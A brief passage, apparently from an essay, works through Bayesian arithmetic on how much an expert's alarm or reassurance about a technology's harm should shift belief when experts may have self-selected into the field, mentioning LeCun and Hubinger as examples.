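These figures change if the experts chose the field because they were already worried. If they raise the alarm about 80 of the 100 harmful technologies and about half of the safe ones, an alarm raises the chance of harm only from 1 to 1.6 per cent, while a reassurance lowers it to 0.4 per cent. By the same reasoning, an alarm from LeCun or a reassurance from Hubinger would be stronger evidence than anything either has said so far.
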